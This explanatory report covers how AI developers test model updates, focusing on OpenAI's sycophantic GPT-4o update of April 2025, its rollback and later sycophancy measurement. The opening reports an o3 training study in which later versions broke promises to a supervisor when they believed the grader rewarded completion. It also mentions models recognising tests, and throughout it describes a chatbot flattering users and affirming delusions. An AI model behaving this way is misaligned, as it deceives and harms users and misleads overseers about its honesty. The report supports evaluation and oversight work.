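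The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
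|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 programming evaluations, though the amount varied between them. Safety training might have reduced this tendency, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they are relevant to any developer that updates a model with more reinforcement learning. A late version could be as honest as an early one on a test that rewards honesty, but behave much worse on a task where it expects a reward for finishing.

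### Six changes at once

A refresh often combines several changes, and a developer may have tested each one separately. Suppose a model scores 90 on a test of accuracy. Adding a reward for warmth alone lowers the score to 89, and so does training the model alone to use saved notes about the user. If the effects added up, the combined model would score 88. Instead it scores 82, perhaps because it now agrees with everything in the notes. Statisticians call the extra loss of 6 points an **interaction**.

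Testing six changes one at a time gives six results, but any of the 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2) might interact, and there are 64 possible combinations (2⁶), including no changes. Testing every combination is sometimes practical for prompts. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) covers 27 combinations of instructions about format, persona and urgency, each tested on 164 programming problems with five models, for a total of 22,140 evaluations. But each combination of training changes needs its own training run.

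Developers have to test the model that contains all six changes, because people will use that one. If it has a fault, they can remove one change at a time and retrain. Anthropic's engineers did the same with lines of Claude Code's prompt, which takes less work than retraining. If a fault disappears when developers remove the warmth reward, it depends on that reward, possibly in combination with something else.

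This search fails if two changes can each cause the fault alone. If two new reward signals both encourage flattery, the model will still flatter users when the developer removes either one. Adding each change separately to the old version would find both. The single additions, the single removals, the old version and the full combination make 14 models instead of 64. That may still be too expensive to do every time, which is a good reason to put fewer changes into each refresh.

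### What the tests leave out

A regression test can find a decline only in something it measures. Developers can widen the search by running both versions on a large sample of ordinary prompts, with proper protection for users' privacy, and reading the pairs of answers that differ most. The readers shouldn't have a fixed list of faults to look for. This won't find everything, but somebody might notice that the new version never disagrees with anyone, even if no test measures that.

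A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between users' and graders' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. They chose their examples by hand and give no rate for such behaviour. Still, a new version could score better than the old one just because it is better at spotting tests. The researchers tried to keep the model from recognising a test by changing its beliefs through training documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. Developers can also compare test results with the model's behaviour during a limited release, and treat a large difference as a fault in the test.

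### Measuring sycophancy

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It is a hard behaviour to test because a sycophantic answer can be factually correct, polite and popular with users. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes several approaches:

- Ask a factual question, then challenge the answer. In one study, the words "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers 46 per cent of the time on average.
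- Increase the pressure. The SycEval benchmark uses four levels of pushback and varies when it comes.
- Look for excessive protection of the user's self-image, as the ELEPHANT benchmark does.

A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake, so a useful comparison of two versions would count corrections separately from switches from right to wrong. Models' scores also change substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting an opinion, so the developer has to use the same wording for both versions and should test more than one phrasing.

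Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested models on requests closer to ordinary advice. They sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, with two messages leaning opposite ways on each. An AI judge counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each answer. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones overall. Sycophancy by this measure shows no significant trend since 2024.

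In an experiment with 1,500 people, the same researchers found that talking to a moderately sycophantic chatbot still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because the participants learned something from it. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of that benefit. This is fairly reassuring about short conversations on economic choices, but it is little evidence about people who are in distress or who talk to a chatbot for months. A developer would need to test those cases separately.

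Most of these measures depend on an AI judge, which also makes mistakes. *PersistBench* (2026) compares one judge's sycophancy scores with human scores for 50 answers. The scores matched exactly for 27 answers and were within one point for 42. When the judge only had to decide whether an answer was acceptable, it caught 25 of 31 sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones, based on calculations from its published accuracy figures.

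Errors of that size can hide a real decline. Suppose an update raises the true rate of sycophantic answers from 10 to 14 per cent. The same judge would report an increase from about 31.7 to 33.9 per cent:

- Before: 0.10 × 25/31 + 0.90 × 5/19 = 31.7%
- After: 0.14 × 25/31 + 0.86 × 5/19 = 33.9%

The true increase is 4 points, but the measured increase is only 2.2, so the update would probably pass a test with a margin of 3 points if the sample were large enough. The European Medicines Agency warns of the same problem in drug trials. An insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false pass more likely.

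Drug companies can check a trial's sensitivity by including a group that takes a placebo. If the trial can't distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, it can't show that two drugs are equally good. An AI developer could do something similar by training a third version to be slightly too flattering and running the same tests on it. If that version passes, the developer needs better tests before it can rely on the updated model's pass.

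## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The company combined several changes to the model's training, ran its usual checks on the result and released it to all ChatGPT users within two days. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

A model can become sycophantic, or too eager to please, by learning to suit the quirks of the people who rate its answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that this can earn high ratings without improving the answers. OpenAI wrote that the April version, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company therefore came to treat the fault as a safety problem.

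### From release to rollback

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the reporters' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In their account, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version without choosing it and the company compares their behaviour with that of other users. Staff called the winning version HH. It was to replace GG, the version OpenAI had released in late March.

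The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI's release note mentioned better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but did not mention a new reward signal.

Complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

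OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend and concluded on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. Free users had that version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

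The prompt edit was a stopgap. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told users that system prompts are too blunt to teach a model something like how to disagree gracefully.

### The causes OpenAI gave

On 2 May OpenAI published an early assessment of the update, which had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

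One change was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI was less sure whether memory contributed. It had seen saved information about a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

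Changes that are harmless alone can combine in this way even if their effects simply add up. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 4 more points than a flattering one. One change gives the flattering answer 3 extra points, and another gives it 2. With either change alone the frank answer still wins, by 1 point or by 2. With both, the flattering answer wins by 1, and training pushes the model towards flattery. (The points are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

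Boeing had also assessed its changes to the 737 MAX one at a time. OpenAI's mistake was different because it did evaluate the combined model before release, but didn't measure the behaviour that had changed.

Later reporting supports the main part of OpenAI's explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examined HH's training and found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But that account also relies on people at OpenAI. Nobody outside the company has retrained the model with the changes removed one by one, so it is unknown how much each change contributed.

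Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the episode was much more than a problem of training methods. The employees' account of how OpenAI chose HH supports this. By April 2025 the company had come to treat the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure of success, and testers given HH were more likely to return daily. A company that picks the candidate people return to most may still pick a flattering one, even with a better reward signal.

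### What each check found

| Check | Result | Could it have detected sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) | Generally good | No, they covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but not sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Met OpenAI's standard | Hardly, they dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B test | Users preferred HH and came back more | No, and flattery could raise the score |
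| Expert testers | Some said the model felt "slightly off" | Yes |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release. Most of them tested whether a malicious person could get harmful help from the model, but a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for other misbehaviour, including deception, but used them more to track general progress than to block a launch.

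The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the test used those ratings again, along with users' preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. A model that had learned to please people would do well on all of these whether or not its advice was sound.

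The same model pleased the testers and annoyed the public, probably because a single compliment is pleasant and the person receiving it can't tell that everyone else is getting it too. Once users posted their conversations online, anyone could see the model calling one bad idea after another brilliant.

The accounts of the expert testing differ. According to OpenAI, its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The team thought the model was too eager to keep a conversation going and to praise the user. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal test results, in which case the people making the decision received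 only a vague version of the team's warning.

Sycophancy was a known problem before the update. As Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025), OpenAI already discouraged it in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made that work part of its release process.

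### The decision to release

OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. The company has since called that decision "the wrong call".

The choice looks worse when we compare how much each result could reveal about a fault in behaviour. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault. If the fault pleases users, an A/B test might pass 90 per cent of both good and faulty updates, so a pass leaves the chance of a fault at 10 per cent. Suppose also that experts call 60 per cent of faulty updates "off", but only 10 per cent of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they will then object to 6 of the 10 faulty ones and 9 of the 90 good ones, so an objection raises the chance of a fault to 6 in 15, or 40 per cent.

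Those figures are invented, and real testers may be less reliable. But holding the update for a few days would have done little harm, since users already had a working model. The experts' objection justified a short delay and a more specific test, but not abandoning the update.

OpenAI could have run a simple version of that test by giving HH and GG the same 100 requests for an opinion, removing the labels from the answers, and asking readers which answer in each pair was more flattering. If the two versions were equally flattering, readers would choose HH about half the time, and they would choose it 65 or more times in fewer than one test in 500. A result that high would have supported "felt slightly off" with evidence that a manager could weigh against the A/B test.

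OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and promised to block launches based on approximate measurements or expert judgement, even when an A/B test looked good.

### The update taken through the steps

Recording the change should have been easy, because OpenAI knew what it had altered, but it made much less of this information public. A business that had built a product on ChatGPT's behaviour could not have learned from the release note that OpenAI had changed how it rewarded the model.

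OpenAI graded the change too low because it judged it by the size of the visible effect it expected. It thought the update was "fairly subtle" and so did not announce it prominently. A new reward signal deserves a higher grade because it can affect the answer to any question.

**Tracing** would have started with the main reward signal and the behaviours it held in check. Reviewers also needed to ask what the changed training depended on. ChatGPT already had thumbs buttons, but the update gave them a new role, much as the new thermostat in the gas heater relied on a sensor that had only run a display. Reviewers needed to ask how the model would change if users rewarded answers that were pleasant but wrong.

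It also mattered which version HH was compared with, because GG was already too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic. In March, before HH existed, he and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Testing HH only against GG would not have shown the effect of changes made before GG. OpenAI also needed to compare HH with a reference version, probably the original GPT-4o of May 2024.

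A model's behavior may drift over several updates. In August 2024 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but wrote in its note on the update that it couldn't yet say exactly how the new answers differed. If a developer selects several updates in a row this way, and people slightly prefer flattery, each update may be a little more flattering than the last.

OpenAI reviewed the update through its ordinary process for model updates. It reserved external testing for its most advanced models and for new products that brought new risks, and it described its safety tests in system cards only for big launches. The tests did not cover the behaviour that had changed, and OpenAI released the update to all users in two days.

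### Would any trigger have required a full review?

No law required OpenAI to review the update again in April 2025. But the kinds of trigger now in use, together with two that other industries rely on, can be applied to it in hindsight:

| Trigger | Full review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Almost certainly not | A refresh uses a small fraction of the compute that went into the base model |
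| Capability | No | OpenAI reported modest gains in science, not an unexpected leap |
| Intended use | Not on paper | ChatGPT was still a general assistant |
| Earlier assumptions no longer valid | Yes | The main reward signal no longer had the same influence |
| Potential for harm | Yes | Hundreds of millions of people used the model, some of them in distress |

Reviewers would answer the question of intended use differently if they looked at how people actually used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people were using it for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. The product had acquired a new use without anyone deciding to give it one, as hernia mesh did when surgeons started using it elsewhere in the body.

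A full review might still have missed the fault. If OpenAI had repeated all its existing tests at the standard of a major launch, it would have learned more about cyberattacks, biological weapons and malicious users, but little about flattery. Outside testers talking freely to the model would have had a better chance of noticing the flattery, since the public noticed it in less than a day without a benchmark. But some of OpenAI's own experts had already noticed a problem, so outside testers would have helped only if their objections could stop the release.

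A limited review with a sycophancy test would therefore have been more useful than a full review without one. Adler asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what such a test would have shown if OpenAI had run it. Sycophancy benchmark results vary with wording, and HH might have passed a test with a loose limit. OpenAI would have needed to set the limit in advance and compare HH with both earlier versions.

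### One per cent or everyone

In a **staged release**, a developer gives an update to a small share of users, looks for trouble, and widens the release only if it finds none. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the company estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share applied in April, a week at each stage would have reached roughly these numbers:

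| Share of users | People reached in a week | With possible signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 3,500 |
| 10% | 50 million | 35,000 |
| 100% | 500 million | 350,000 |

Most of the people in the last column would not have come to harm, and HH was live for less than a week. The column also leaves out people who are merely prone to delusional thinking. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this group may be most at risk, and that studies estimate it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the population.

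A release to 1 per cent of users would have exposed far fewer people and still been large enough to reveal an obvious fault. If one in 10,000 of those users had complained, OpenAI would have received 500 complaints.

However, OpenAI had already run something like the first stage of a slow release, because the A/B test gave HH to a small number of users. It failed as a safeguard because the company was watching what they liked. A slow release reduces harm only if someone is looking for signs of it early on.

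Reading a random sample of conversations would have been a useful first step. If 5 per cent of the new model's answers were badly flattering, someone who read 100 of them would have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and could then check whether the old version did the same. But random reading is a poor way to find rare cases. A sample of 1,000 users would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania. Finding them requires an automated search with strong privacy protection. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

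### Conditions for rolling back

A developer can also decide before the release what would make it reverse an update. Otherwise the people who built the update have to decide under pressure, when they have good reason to hope that the complaints will fade. For GPT-4o, the conditions might have been:

- On 1,000 requests for an opinion on a poor plan, the new version endorses the plan at least 3 points more often than its predecessor, or 5 points more often than the reference version.
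- In live conversations that show signs of delusion, the new version affirms the false belief more often than the old one did.
- Readers who don't know which version is which pick the new one as more flattering in at least 60 of 100 pairs.
- Complaints about the same behaviour reach three times their usual number on any day.

Setting the limits early matters more than their exact values. They can be fairly sensitive, because a false alarm only means that users spend a few days with a model they already had. The plan should also name the person who can order the reversal, including at a weekend.

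OpenAI's reversal of its o4-mini update in June 2025 worked in roughly this way, because automated monitoring detected the problem and the company didn't have to wait for the public to object. But content flags are designed to catch prohibited material, so they would not catch a compliment about a cereal café.

The developer also has to make sure that the version it returns to is sound. OpenAI returned to GG, although Altman had included it among the sycophantic versions, because going back further would have meant losing GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. This problem comes from combining many changes in one update. If OpenAI had released the coding improvements separately, it could have kept them while reversing the changes in personality.

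### The case for a quick correction

Some would call the episode a success for light review. Users spotted the fault within a day, a prompt edit reduced it within three days, and almost everyone had the previous model back by the fifth day. OpenAI then explained its mistake in unusual detail. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, compared the explanation to a good report on a service outage. Fully reviewing all five major updates to GPT-4o would have delayed useful improvements and, without the right test, might still have missed this fault. OpenAI argues that it can't predict every subtle change in tone and that real use helps it find them.

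This defence has considerable merit, because a developer can't test for everything and being able to restore an earlier model within a day is an advantage over aviation and medicine. But it depends on the fault being obvious. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote at the time that people had noticed only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered more skilfully could stay in use for months.

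The people a sycophantic model harms most are also the least likely to complain. The users who mocked the model online mostly knew that the ideas they gave it were bad, but someone who believes they have discovered the secret of the universe has no reason to press the thumbs-down button when ChatGPT agrees.

It is unclear how much harm HH did in the few days it was live. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. They report that such conversations continued through the spring and summer of 2025, so HH can't have caused most of the crises. The cases are better evidence about the versions OpenAI kept. The rollback ended the most conspicuous flattery but left a milder form of it, which drew far less public attention.

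### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two posts OpenAI promised to change how it tests, approves and announces updates. Its later record is mixed:

| Promise in spring 2025 | Later record |
|---|---|
| Make sycophancy tests part of the release process | The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports scores |
| Let problems with behaviour block a launch | GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before wide internal use, but those concerned more than flattery |
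| Sometimes offer an optional "alpha" test before release | The release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 mention none |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Done in some notices, missing from others |
| Give users more control over personality | Users can choose a style and adjust its warmth |

The tests are the clearest improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones.

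Those are large reductions, but the evidence for them has the same weakness as the A/B test in April. OpenAI trained the model using a sycophancy score and then used sycophancy scores to measure the improvement. If the scoring misses some subtle kinds of flattery, training could remove only the obvious kinds. The card also compares GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not HH, so readers can't tell how bad the withdrawn version was.

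Outside evaluations give this some support. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it couldn't recognise harmful patterns over a long conversation. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance later. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on that month's refresh and reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health with the refresh. The following month, its card for GPT-5.1 included results for both the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, so readers can follow the changes over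 more than one update. By contrast, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) names the previous Instant model as its main comparison.

The power to block a launch is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block even internal use of the model, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. The public release was also staged, and 9to5Mac reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first. OpenAI took these precautions mainly because the model could carry out cyberattacks. They show that the company can hold a model back, but not that it would hold back a popular chatbot for being too agreeable.

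OpenAI kept its promise about announcements best in the first weeks. Two release notes from June 2025, for a voice update and for o3-pro, have sections on limitations. The notes for the Instant updates of February, March and May 2026 describe improvements but list no known limitations in the models' behaviour. The August update is missing from the log, but it had its own long announcement with a link to a system card.

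### The pull towards flattery since then

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Such a goal doesn't require flattery, but it favours models that users return to, and returning users had helped to make HH look like the best candidate.

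OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In announcing this on 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from these users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o stayed available to software developers, so products built on it could continue to use it.

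Sycophancy also occurs in other developers' models, and it can be concentrated in a few subjects. In a passage from May 2026 that Willison quotes, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour by Claude in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. A developer that checked only the average across all subjects could miss worsening sycophancy in the conversations where people are most likely to want agreement.

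On 29 October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to make it less flattering. The change applied to free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who weren't signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, it applied only to the model used after a user runs out of GPT-6 messages. Releasebot's copy of the notice includes no measurement of how flattering the model was before or after the update.
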